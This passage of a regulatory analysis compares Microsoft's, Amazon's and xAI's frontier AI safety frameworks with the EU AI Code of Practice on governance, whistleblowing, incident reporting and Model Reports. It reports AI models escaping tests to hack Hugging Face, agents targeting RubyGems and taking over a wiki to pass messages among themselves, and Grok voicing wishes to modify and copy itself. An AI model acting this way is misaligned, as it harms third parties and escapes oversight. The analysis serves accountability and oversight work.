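But receiving a report is a much smaller job than monitoring a process. Amazon did not ask the Chief Security Officer to check whether the tests were good enough. It left release decisions to "senior leadership", which could include the head of development, and did not explain what would happen if the Chief Security Officer wanted to delay a release and the head of development did not.

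The duty to report also applied only once a model reached a threshold, and Amazon's thresholds were high. The duty would not have covered Nova 2.0 Lite, which was below the CBRN threshold when Amazon added safeguards to it. The framework didn't assign anyone responsibility for deciding to add them.

Amazon made the framework part of its company-wide responsible-AI governance programme to provide oversight, which would let people elsewhere in the company see whether teams were following it. Amazon gave no oversight role to its board or to a comparable independent body.

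### Who were xAI's risk owners?

xAI covered the whole subject in one sentence, under the heading "Responsibility for Risks". It said that it used the approach of designating risk owners and made them responsible for "proactively mitigating identified risks". The idea is sound, and it is the same one that the Code calls ownership. But if xAI had made a junior engineer the owner of biological risk, with no power to delay a release, it would still have kept to its framework.

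xAI left the other three responsibilities unassigned. The Future of Life Institute found no oversight body in the framework, no internal body to support and monitor risk management, and no internal or external audit. It also found that xAI had not explicitly defined how it reached decisions about deployment.

xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 although its MASK result was over the limit, so somebody must have decided that the result was acceptable. Under Microsoft's framework, the Executive Officers would have been responsible for such a decision, even if a delegate had made it. Under xAI's, the person responsible could have been the owner of the risk, the head of the coding team or the chief executive, and a reader can't tell whether anyone without a stake in the launch had to agree.

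xAI might answer that it was a young company in which the people at the top knew about every important release, so that committees would only have slowed it down. There is something to this, and the Code does allow for differences in size and complexity. But naming the person who makes a decision takes one line. It is arguably more important in a company with few formal procedures, where so much depends on that person's judgement.

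### What would an auditor have checked?

Auditing is different from testing. If a test measures whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, an auditor checks whether the company ran that test when it had promised to, whether the right people saw the result before the launch, and whether anyone changed the pass mark afterwards.

Auditors need firm commitments to check. At Microsoft, an auditor could take the last five frontier models and check whether the company had screened each one again within six months. At Amazon, an auditor could check whether the three recipients had received a report on every model that exceeded a threshold. An auditor at xAI would have had much less to check because so many of the framework's provisions were optional. The two limits on deployment were the main exceptions, and an audit of Grok Code Fast 1 would have immediately found the MASK result.

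xAI did mention that it would regularly review its own adherence to the framework. The remark appeared in a list of information that the company "may publish", and xAI gave no indication of who would carry out the review. If the risk owners did it, they would be marking their own work. Amazon's outside reviews of its Nitro system concerned the design of the technology and would not have shown whether Amazon's staff followed the framework.

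Neglect of internal audit was common in the industry. Seven of the twelve companies in SaferAI's study scored 0% on it.

### Did the responsible people get enough resources?

Measure 8.2 requires a company's management bodies to oversee how it allocates staff, money, access to information and computing power. None of the three frameworks contained such a commitment, although all three companies had already agreed in Seoul to devote sufficient resources to this work.

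Safety teams need computing power, which is easy to overlook. Elicitation can take many runs of a model on long tasks, using the same kind of chips that the research teams want for training the next model. If the safety team has to wait for chips, it may run each task twice instead of twenty times. The results will then look reassuring mainly because the model had few chances to succeed.

Microsoft came closest of the three. It promised to give its Executive Officers documentation on each model, but it promised nothing to the people who carried out the tests.

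Companies can disclose some information about their safety resources, though they could reasonably object that budgets are confidential and that headcounts reveal little about quality. The Future of Life Institute's comparison records that Z.ai, a Chinese developer for which it found no public safety framework, has 20 to 30 full-time technical staff on its safety teams. That figure doesn't show whether the teams are large enough, but someone could compare it with next year's. The Code does not require a number, and a sentence stating that the board reviews the safety teams' resources every year would have helped considerably.

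### Could employees raise the alarm?

Employees are often the first to know that a company has skipped a test or played down a result, so the Code includes protections for them in its examples of a healthy risk culture. Staff should be able to challenge decisions, and the company should act on internal reports and remind workers of its whistleblower policy every year. It should also not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks, if that person has reasonable grounds to believe the information.

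Microsoft let employees report concerns about the framework, how the company was applying it, or its AI governance in general. They could do so anonymously and with protection from retaliation. xAI made a similar promise for reports that it was not following its framework. The Future of Life Institute's table leaves out xAI's internal channel for these reports, which makes xAI look slightly worse than it was. Amazon's framework had no comparable promise, although a company of its size will have general channels for complaints.

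xAI went further than Microsoft in one direction, by stating that its employees had whistleblower protections for taking concerns to government agencies. However, it mentioned these only for "imminent threats to public safety". An employee who learned that xAI had stopped testing for biological risks would have found a serious problem without being able to point to an imminent threat. The Code's wording, which covers systemic risks in general, would protect that employee.

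A reporting channel also needs someone who receives the reports and can act on them. If an engineer had noticed the MASK result before the launch of Grok Code Fast 1 and anonymously reported it as a breach of the framework, xAI had not specified who would receive the report, and its framework named no board committee or risk officer who could have acted on it. Anthropic sent such reports to its board and to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out its framework. It also prohibited non-disparagement clauses that could discourage people from raising safety concerns.

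The Code itself gives whistleblowers only weak protection. It lists non-retaliation as just one example of an indicator of a healthy culture, so a company could try to argue that its culture was healthy on other grounds. The example also covers only information given to "competent authorities", so a person who went to a journalist would have to rely on the law. Companies still have their duties under the EU's whistleblower directive, but in the statement that opens the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, the experts who led the drafting named whistleblower protection as a remaining gap in the law.

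The companies said little about the rest of Measure 8.3. None promised to protect the independence of its risk assessors through pay or promotion, or to ask staff whether they felt able to speak up. xAI mentioned an employee survey, but it was about future developments in AI, not the company's own culture. xAI referred to "safety culture" only as something it might look into after a dangerous event.

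### What xAI changed in 2026

In its June 2026 framework, xAI kept the risk owners and also assigned them to monitor for critical incidents and imminent threats, using internal tests, automated alerts, comments on X and reports from staff and users. This brings their role closer to the Code's definition of ownership, which includes managing the response to serious incidents.

xAI now also writes that it has internal governance structures designed to meet the requirements of applicable laws and to make sure that it carries out the framework. Among its practices it lists continuing legal and compliance reviews. Such reviews would normally count as support and monitoring, which xAI had assigned to nobody in 2025.

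xAI also supports its security standards with SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which an independent auditor checks whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. These evaluations cover information security, so they would not show whether xAI had tested a model properly or had good reasons for releasing it.

xAI counts "employee escalation" among the ways incidents and threats may come to light, so reports from employees now have a clearer destination. But if the risk owner ignored a warning, an employee who escalates the problem may be reporting it to the person responsible for it.

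## Did the frameworks provide for reporting serious incidents?

None of the three companies promised to tell a regulator about a serious incident, and none set a deadline for telling anyone. Microsoft let outsiders report incidents to the company, and Amazon had a procedure for fixing reported problems. xAI wrote that it "may" notify law enforcement of an imminent threat and "may" review the event afterwards. Under the Code, a company has between two and 15 days to send a first report to the AI Office.

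The duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office is in Article 55 of the AI Act, which was already law, though not yet applicable, when Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks. The Code was not yet final, but that doesn't fully excuse the gaps in them. The duty applied by the time xAI published the final version of its framework.

### What counts as a serious incident?

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these outcomes:

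- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A single death is enough, whereas xAI's framework concentrated on much larger disasters.

The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, which are not on the Act's list. They include cyberattacks, the theft of a model's weights and a model copying out its own weights. The Code mentions the theft of weights by name and sets a deadline for reporting it, so a signatory would have a weak argument that a theft was not a serious incident until it hurt someone. The argument has some support in the Code's glossary, which says that the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation.

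A near miss, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, needs no report of its own.

### What Commitment 9 requires

The Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*), but it doesn't specify a number of days. Samwald and colleagues set the deadlines in days in Commitment 9 of the Code's safety chapter, along with rules on how to find incidents and what to record.

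To find incidents, a company must consider its methods for monitoring models after release and check other sources, such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. Users, companies that build on the model and other third parties must also be able to report incidents, so the company must tell them about any direct reporting channels.

For each incident, the company records and reports nine things, as far as it knows them:

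1. when the incident started and ended
2. the harm, and who suffered it
3. the chain of events that led to it
4. which model was involved
5. what material shows the model's involvement
6. what the company has done or plans to do about it
7. what the company recommends that the authorities do
8. the root cause, including the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed
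9. any related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses

The deadline for the first report depends on the kind of harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

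The deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, which may be long after the incident. If the police tell a company in July that an attacker used its model to shut down a power station in May, the two days start in July. The company must also report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model contributed.

The first report on an attack on a power station is due within two days, but it needs only items 1 to 7, and the company may state that it does not yet have some of the information. The company then updates the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. A final report with all nine items is due within 60 days of the resolution. The company keeps its records for at least five years from the date of the record or of the incident, whichever is later.

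A company might also hesitate to report an incident because doing so could look like a confession, but the Code states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Code also says that companies must prepare in advance because evidence may be scattered or overwritten by the time they learn of an incident. For example, a company that deletes its logs after 30 days and learns of a death after 40 may be unable to recover its model's conversations with the person who died.

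The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025. Its fields follow the information that Commitment 9 requires, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

### The frameworks compared

| | Microsoft | Amazon | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels for outsiders to report incidents | Met | Partly met | Partly met |
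| Search of other sources, such as the press | Not met | Not met | Partly met |
| Investigation and records | Not met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Report to the AI Office or another authority | Not met | Not met | Partly met |
| Deadline for the first report | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Follow-up and final reports | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Records kept for five years | Not met | Not met | Not met |

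Microsoft had the best arrangements for hearing about incidents. It provided channels for employees, customers and outsiders to report concerns about a model, including "serious incidents that may pose public safety and national security risks". This description was narrower than the Act's, which includes a single death or a breach of someone's fundamental rights, neither of which would normally threaten national security or the wider public. But people could report any concern about how a model performed, so Microsoft could have heard about these cases too.

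Microsoft promised to apply "mitigations and remediation as appropriate" and to adjust its documentation for customers. It did not commit to finding the cause of an incident or say that anyone would inform the authorities.

Amazon covered the subject in one sentence, under the heading "Incident Response Protocols". It said it had ways to escalate and respond to reported AI safety incidents, including jailbreaks, so that it could fix them quickly. Amazon did not define "AI safety incidents", but the term is broad enough to cover almost everything on the Act's list. It promised investigations only when it detected signs that an employee might be misusing access to sensitive material.

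Amazon mentioned sharing information with government agencies about threats to its security. If a hacking group tries a new technique, for example, Amazon can warn the government and other companies so that they can defend themselves. In an incident report, a company instead tells the regulator what its own model did, whom it harmed and which safeguards failed, which the company has much less reason to volunteer.

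xAI was the only one of the three to write about informing the authorities. If it learned of an imminent threat of a significantly harmful event, including loss of control, and decided that a warning was justified, it "may notify and cooperate with" law enforcement. This extended to any agency that xAI thought could help prevent or limit the harm, a description that could fit the AI Office. The provision earns its "partly met" only just, because it was optional and applied to threats. An event that had come and gone without warning would not clearly have fallen under it.

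xAI also "may" have carried out a post-mortem after resolving an event. The review would have focused on systemic factors, such as the company's safety culture, whose improvement could have prevented the event. This is a useful question that goes beyond most of the Code's nine items. It does not replace the eighth, however, which requires the company to work out what the model produced and why.

### How would the companies have handled a theft?

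Suppose a company discovers on Tuesday 1 September 2026 that someone has stolen the weights of its best model. The Code treats this as a serious cybersecurity breach, so the timetable looks like this:

| Latest date | Step | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 6 September 2026 | First report | Items 1 to 7 |
| 4 October 2026 | Follow-up | Corrections, and whatever the company has learned about items 8 and 9 |
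| 1 November 2026 | Follow-up | The same |
| 9 January 2027 | Final report, if the company resolves the case on 10 November | All nine items |

The date of the theft does not affect the deadline. If the thief copied the weights in June and the company noticed on 1 September, the first report is due by 6 September. But if a theft already seemed likely from the company's logs on 28 August, the report would arguably have been due by 2 September. 6 September is a Sunday, and the company may not have until Monday, because the Code sets this deadline in days, although it uses business days elsewhere.

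Under the Code, an incident counts as resolved once the company has repaired the harm "if possible" and taken steps to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The company could therefore resolve this case even though it can't get the stolen weights back. By 10 November, it might have fixed the security flaw and worked out what someone could do with a copy of the model that has no filters.

The theft could also lead to a second incident. If the company learned on 20 September that the thief had used the model to permanently disable part of a power grid, it would have until 22 September to report that. The Code lets a company combine reports only for similar incidents.

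None of the three frameworks of 2025 would have required a report on any of the dates in the table.

Under Microsoft's framework, the theft would have called for mitigation and perhaps a change to the guidance for customers. Microsoft also promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, so its staff might have drawn lessons from the theft by the following spring.

Amazon would probably have reacted fastest. Its security teams work around the clock at four operations centres, which hand over to one another every six hours. They would have handed the case over about 20 times before 6 September, and without a shared record of what happened, the details to be reported under the Code could easily have been lost. Amazon's framework didn't mention such a record for AI incidents.

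xAI would first have had to decide whether the theft created an imminent threat. That would have been a reasonable conclusion for a model like Grok 4, which outscored expert virologists once xAI had removed its safeguards. xAI could then have called the police, or decided not to. Two of the other steps in its framework, blocking users' accounts and shutting down the system, would have done nothing about a copy running on the thief's computers. After 10 November it could have carried out a post-mortem, and much of that work would have been useful for the final report.

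### Could the existing security teams do the work?

For a theft like this one, a company could extend a process it already has. Security teams routinely establish when a break-in began, what the intruder took and how to keep them out, which covers much of the first report. Large companies are also used to short deadlines, since the EU's data protection law gives them 72 hours to report most breaches of personal data. Microsoft and Amazon would mainly have had to add the AI Office to the list of bodies they inform, adopt its form and make someone responsible for the follow-ups.

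Some companies will also have to report incidents under the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. The law firm Latham & Watkins advises companies covered by both sets of rules to align their two reporting processes where possible.

A security team is less suited to the other categories. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to stop eating, there is no break-in for security tools to detect. The company may first hear of it from a parent, a journalist or a lawyer. Somebody then has to find the conversations, judge whether the model contributed to the harm and decide whether the 15 days have started. This takes people who understand the model, the law and, in this case, eating disorders. Companies that run consumer products have complaints staff, but those staff need to know which complaints to pass on and how quickly.

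Neither team is well suited to handle a third kind of incident, in which a company's own model attacks somebody else. Several models escaped in 2026, but security staff mostly watch for outsiders trying to break in.

### What did the Commission ask about the incidents of 2026?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Days later Anthropic said that Claude models had hacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Commission officials said both companies had told them before the news became public, according to a report carried by Euronext.

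OpenAI formally reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but not a May incident in which its agents targeted RubyGems, a registry of software packages. Independent researchers revealed the incident in September and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that the agents had performed harmless tasks and collected public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quoted a Commission spokesperson confirming that the company had sent no formal report on the case, and suggested that OpenAI might be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly.

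Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported another incident, in which its agents took over a disused German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there, partly to pass messages to one another. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported it. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, says a Commission spokesperson confirmed that a report had arrived but refused to say when OpenAI sent it.

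The wiki is a hard case for the Code because the agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm. The Next Web pointed out that such misbehaviour has no obvious reporting deadline. Outside researchers discovered it, as they did in the RubyGems case, so a company that watches only its own systems may miss what its models do elsewhere. Such researchers could have used Microsoft's channels to report what they found. Neither case would probably have met the trigger in xAI's framework, which was an imminent threat of a significantly harmful event.

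Lawyers also disagree about whether the reporting duty covers models that a company is still testing. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably falls outside the duty, because Article 2(8) of the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable but that future ones may not be. For signatories, the Code's wording favours reporting, because Commitment 9 applies "along the entire model lifecycle", which explicitly includes development before release. Whether the Commission could fine a company for not reporting an incident during testing would still depend on the Act.

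The Commission had demanded information from both companies by 9 October, while the lawyers still disagreed, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post summarising a Euronews article, reports that the Commission had found the companies' voluntarily provided documents insufficient.

The Commission's questions, as Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays them, were these:

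- How many incidents had there been?
- Where had they affected the EU?
- How had the companies changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response?

The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still studying the answers and could open formal investigations that month or in January.

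A company that did only what the three 2025 frameworks described would have had trouble answering these questions. It couldn't have counted its incidents without a register, which none of the frameworks provided for. To say where an incident affected the EU, it would have needed a record of the victims. The frameworks provided some basis for answering only the question about changes in practice, through xAI's optional post-mortem and Microsoft's six-monthly discussion.

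### Incident reporting in the 2026 versions

xAI gave the subject its own section in June 2026. It now says that it will investigate the causes and effects of critical incidents, and it accepts reports from companies that build on its models. When the law requires xAI to report an incident, it promises to send the authorities its report on time.

This turns an option into a promise, but xAI still names no authority and gives no number of days. It also ties the deadlines to "applicable laws and regulations", and the AI Act's only deadline is "without undue delay". The Code, which xAI has signed, sets limits of two, five, 10 and 15 days, and xAI could easily have repeated them. The post-mortem remains optional, and the list of possible responses no longer mentions law enforcement.

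Microsoft's 2026 framework uses incident monitoring to identify new risks, which is a separate task from reporting incidents.

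## What did companies have to start giving the regulator?

Besides reporting any incidents, a company under the Code must give the AI Office its unredacted framework and, for each new model, a Model Report on the risks and safeguards. None of the three companies promised in its 2025 framework to give a regulator either document. Microsoft already prepared much of the material for a Model Report, but for its own executives. Amazon published detailed test results, while xAI released Grok 4 without publishing any safety results.

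### When is each document due?

Suppose a company releases its first model covered by the Code on Monday 1 March 2027. Under the rules set out by Samwald and colleagues, it would have these deadlines:

| Latest date | What the company has to do |
|---|---|
| 15 February 2027 | Confirm its framework |
| 22 February 2027 | Give the AI Office the unredacted framework |
| 1 March 2027 | Give the AI Office the Model Report |
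| 1 September 2027 | Update the Model Report |
| 1 March 2028 | Review the framework |
| 1 March 2037 | Keep its technical documentation until at least this date |

A framework is "confirmed" once everyone required to approve it has done so, and the company then has five business days to give it to the regulator. The first two dates may come earlier than in the table, because the company must also confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model falls under the systemic-risk rules.

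Only a company's most capable models need the September update. The company can skip it if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace the model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. An update is due sooner if something seriously undermines the company's reasons for accepting the risks, such as a new testing method that shows the original results were wrong.

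A company can submit the Model Report up to 15 business days late, or by 22 March in this example, if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company immediately provides an interim report with its reasons for going ahead with the release. The interim report can leave out the full test results, so people could be using the model for three weeks before the regulator sees them.

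### What does the yearly review cover?

The review has two parts. For adequacy, the company assesses whether its framework suits how it develops and uses its models now and how it expects to over the next 12 months. For adherence, it lists every time it failed to follow the framework since the last review, and why. If a failure could happen again, the company needs a plan to prevent it.

A company must review its framework before the 12 months are up if certain events occur. One is a serious incident or near miss involving another company's model, if that model is similar enough to cast doubt on the company's own. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, other developers of capable agents arguably had to check whether their frameworks were still good enough.

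xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 with a dishonesty rate above the company's own limit. In the adherence review, it would have had to record this as a departure from its framework or explain why it was not one. However, the Code does not explicitly require a company to send the review to the AI Office, only the framework and any updates. The Office can ask for records of key decisions, but it first has to know that there is something to ask about.

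Every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what the company changed and why. In August 2025, xAI dropped its example limits on dangerous capabilities and several of its proposed tests for loss of control without giving the reason this rule would have required.

### What goes into a Model Report?

The main contents are:

- a description of the model, including its training, its system prompt and the topics on which it should refuse instructions
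- a detailed justification of why its risks are acceptable, with the safety margins and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold
- all test results that help in understanding the risks, with an account of how the company ran and scored each test
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- the safeguards, their limitations and the security measures
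- any available reports from outside evaluators, or a justification for not using any
- plans for the next six months, including how the company will develop the model further, how later models may differ and which new safeguards it intends to add

The conditions in the second item stop a company from forgetting its assumptions. xAI accepted the dishonesty of Grok Code Fast 1 partly because it did not expect many people to use the model as a general assistant. In a Model Report, xAI would have had to list widespread general use as a condition that would undermine this justification. If the model then became popular for general chat, xAI would have had to update the report.

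The samples have to be random because a company that chose its own could pick the most reassuring ones. But five samples can miss a problem. Suppose a safety filter cut the model off in 10% of the runs of a hacking test, so that the test understated what the model could do. The chance that five random samples would include at least one of those runs is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. With 50 samples it would be over 99%. The AI Office can ask for more than five, and for important tests it probably should.

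The six-month plans are the most commercially sensitive item. A company may redact a Model Report only where national security law requires it, so it can't withhold these plans as trade secrets. But EU law requires the AI Office to keep such information confidential. The plans give the Office time to prepare. If a company intends to give its next model far more autonomy, for example, the Office can look for people who know how to test it.

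The company must also report developments that could change the risks more widely, such as a new way to make models more capable or signs that a model's written reasoning has become harder for humans to follow.

The unit responsible for using the new powers had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If 15 companies each released two models a year and updated one report, the unit would receive 45 reports a year, or almost one a week. That seems manageable, though it would leave the unit limited time to test models itself.

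### What had the companies already promised?

| | Microsoft | Amazon | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly review of the framework | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Changelog for every update | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Written justification for releasing each model | Partly met | Partly met | Not met |
| Unredacted documents for the regulator | Not met | Not met | Partly met |
| Report updated every six months | Partly met | Not met | Not met |
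| Records kept for ten years | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Public summaries | Met | Partly met | Partly met |

Of these subjects, Measure 1.1 explicitly requires a framework to cover only the process for updates, so the other gaps are smaller faults.

Microsoft promised "an explicit discussion" every six months on how its framework might need to improve, which is twice as often as the Code requires. This is different from checking whether staff have followed the existing rules, which Microsoft's internal auditors could have done, though the framework set no timetable for them. The document ended with a change log, which at the time listed only the first version.

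Microsoft's internal paperwork was already close to a Model Report, since the executives who approved a release received test results and a written case for it. Microsoft would mainly have had to add safety margins, random samples, the conditions under which that case would no longer hold, and its plans for the next six months, and then send the report to the regulator.

Amazon promised to revisit its framework at least once a year and to publish information about its safety evaluations when it launched a frontier model. Its report on Nova Premier, by Krishna and colleagues, went well beyond a typical summary. It described the tests, gave the scores and included unflattering results. Amazon did not promise to describe its safeguards, which a public summary under the Code must include. Its ten-year rule for data-centre access records did not cover its model tests.

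xAI put its test results on a list of things it "may publish". The same list mentioned a regular review of its own adherence to the framework, the half of the yearly review that Microsoft and Amazon left out. xAI also wrote that it "may" give government agencies unredacted versions of what it published. This earns it a "partly met" that the other two did not get, although it could have given the agencies nothing and still have kept to its framework.

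The Code requires a company to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Microsoft had promised, without any such condition, to publish information about a model's capabilities, evaluations and risk classification. If Microsoft replaced that promise with the Code's wording, the public might learn less about its models, even though the regulator would learn more.

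### How did Grok 4 come out without a safety report?

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Eight days later, Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported that the company had published no system card, another name for a model card, and had not answered questions about whether one existed. Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, denied that the company had done no safety testing. He said it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

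Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless". Marks works for a competitor, but his complaint was reasonable because, without a report, outsiders could not tell which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly or whether the results warranted more safeguards. Google and OpenAI had also drawn criticism for publishing safety reports only after releasing the models.

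Meanwhile, users found two faults in Grok 4. When asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Elon Musk, xAI's founder, had said on the subject. When asked for its surname, it searched the internet and answered "MechaHitler", a name that an earlier version of Grok had called itself the week before while praising Adolf Hitler. xAI explained both faults, changed the model's instructions and published the details.

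A test for weapons risks might not have revealed either fault. But a Model Report must also explain how the company intends its model to behave, including the principles the model should follow. The AI Office could then have compared Grok's deference to Musk with what xAI had intended, instead of relying on xAI's later explanation.

xAI published the Grok 4 model card on 20 August, six weeks after the release. If the Code had applied, the AI Office would have needed an interim report in July and the full one by 30 July at the latest, even with the longest extension. It did not apply yet, because the legal duties began only on 2 August. xAI had signed the safety chapter by the time the duties began, as Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reported.

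### Would a later model card pass as a Model Report?

xAI was documenting its models much better by April 2026, when it published its system card for Grok 4.20. The card has four tables of results, covers deception and manipulation as well as weapons, and gives scores for dangerous capabilities measured without safeguards. xAI may have given the AI Office a fuller document than this public one, but comparing the card with three items from the Code still shows how much a Model Report adds.

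The first item is the company's reasons for accepting the risk. xAI gave its overall judgement in one sentence, writing that it did not consider Grok 4.20, with safeguards, significantly riskier than its earlier models. That comparison is reassuring only if the earlier models were safe enough, and the results were mixed. Grok 4.20 lied on 27% of the questions in MASK, down from 43% for Grok 4. But when its system prompt encouraged misuse, it cooperated in 32% of the audited cases, up from 16%. xAI attributed the increase to the model becoming better at following instructions. In a Model Report, xAI would also have had to justify accepting the risk anyway and say how much room for error it had left.

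The card includes no random samples of the model's output. When xAI asked Grok what it would do if it had no duties or constraints, the model expressed desires to modify itself, increase its own intelligence and spread copies of itself. The summary doesn't make clear whether Grok was playing along with a hypothetical question or returning to the idea unprompted, but a few transcripts might.

Finally, the card contains little about the next six months. xAI wrote that it would explore real-time safety monitoring, improve its filters and make its audits more realistic. The Code calls for such safeguard plans, but xAI did not describe how it would develop the model further or how later models might differ. It could hardly have published those details, because its competitors would read them.

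### Whom did the AI Office question first?

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information under the AI Act on Monday 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in dealings with the Office. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August, so the date of 29 August given in some accounts must be wrong. That date probably comes from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, which The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) quoted and dated to the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

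More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, but not all of them got the same questions. Mätzler writes that developers of models with systemic risk received additional ones about their duties under Article 55. Virkkunen described the safety questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. They covered:

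- how companies prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

A good Model Report would already answer much of this, since it has to describe the company's security measures and the access that outside evaluators received. The AI Office may have asked anyway because some recipients had not signed the Code or had models old enough not to need a report until 2027. The reports it had received may also have contained too little detail.

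The Commission did not name the recipients. OpenAI and Anthropic are known from press reports in October to have received requests, which the reports linked to the summer's hacking incidents. It is unclear whether these were the August requests or later ones. According to Bot Mutiny, Virkkunen said they covered security, external evaluation and monitoring, which closely matches the August questions. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) described the AI Office as investigating the two companies, but a request for information is only a preliminary step and may not lead to a formal investigation.

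Nobody has publicly confirmed whether Microsoft, Amazon or xAI received a request. Euractiv asked five other developers whether the Commission had contacted them and got no immediate answer. There were more than 30 recipients, so at least one of the three companies was probably among them. Virkkunen said the Commission had skipped some developers because it was already in close contact with them, so not receiving a request would not be a sign of trouble.

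If the three companies did receive the safety questions, their 2025 frameworks would have helped least in answering the question about theft by an AI, because none of the frameworks listed a current measure specifically against such theft.

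## Did other companies' frameworks have the same gaps?

Cohere, NVIDIA, G42, Naver, Magic and Meta also published frameworks, and these mostly had the same gaps. None of the six covered both loss of control and harmful manipulation, but each did better than xAI, Microsoft or Amazon on some point. Cohere is the only one of the six that has signed the Code.

In SaferAI's scoring study, Cohere scored lowest of the twelve companies, at 8% overall. The other five scored between 8% and Anthropic's 34%.

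### Cohere and NVIDIA: risks in particular uses

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, published its framework on 11 February 2025. Cohere (2025) rated the likelihood and severity of four harms based on how customers use its models. For example, Cohere considered discrimination both likely and severe when a model summarises CVs for a hiring manager. It thought a request for malware could cause very severe harm, but that this was unlikely because businesses control how staff use their software.

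Cohere came closest to the Code with these ratings, because the Code requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of harm. Its clearest gap was the lack of any threshold for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Cohere argued that research on such dangers was immature. It said that studies of biological weapons, for instance, looked at access to information but not at the other steps an attacker must take, and did not systematically compare language models with the internet. That was a fair criticism of much early work, but it is a reason to run better studies. Under the Code, a company can conclude that a specified risk is low only after analysing it.

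Cohere considered a model safe to launch if tests showed "no significant regressions" from its earlier models. A new model that refused dangerous requests as often as the last one but knew far more virology would pass, even though its answers to the requests it didn't refuse would be more dangerous.

Cohere was clearer about who was responsible for releases, because its chief executive delegated the final decision to the Chief Scientist. But a chief scientist normally runs research, a conflict of interest that the Code's separate risk executive is meant to avoid. Cohere also promised independent penetration tests (simulated break-ins) before major releases, and its disclosure policy protected outsiders who looked for security flaws by legitimate means. Its research lab offered academics and nonprofits subsidised access to its models. This was firmer than xAI's offer, which was worded only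 as "may", but the Code calls for free access.

NVIDIA makes most of the chips used to train AI models and also has its own models. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company scores each model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, capabilities and autonomy, then uses the highest of the three scores. Object-recognition software gets a 1 for use in a shop and a 3 for use in a hospital. A frontier model gets a 5, so an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee, has to approve its risk assessment.

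Engineers then score each hazard by multiplying three numbers between 1 and 4:

- how likely it is
- how severe it is
- how hard it is to detect and predict

The result lies between 1 and 64. This is the most explicit method of estimating risk in any of the six frameworks, and risk estimation is the obligation that NVIDIA came closest to meeting. But NVIDIA measures severity by how long a harm lasts and how suddenly it begins, so a sudden, permanent injury gets the same severity score whether it affects one person or a million. In one example, three safeguards reduce the risk score for disinformation from 49 to 5. The 49 can only be illustrative, because the nearest score the formula can produce is 48.

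NVIDIA's clearest gap was that it set no score above which it would refuse to release a model. A committee could approve a hazard with the maximum score of 64 without breaking any of the framework's rules.

### Meta, G42, Magic and Naver: thresholds for severe risks

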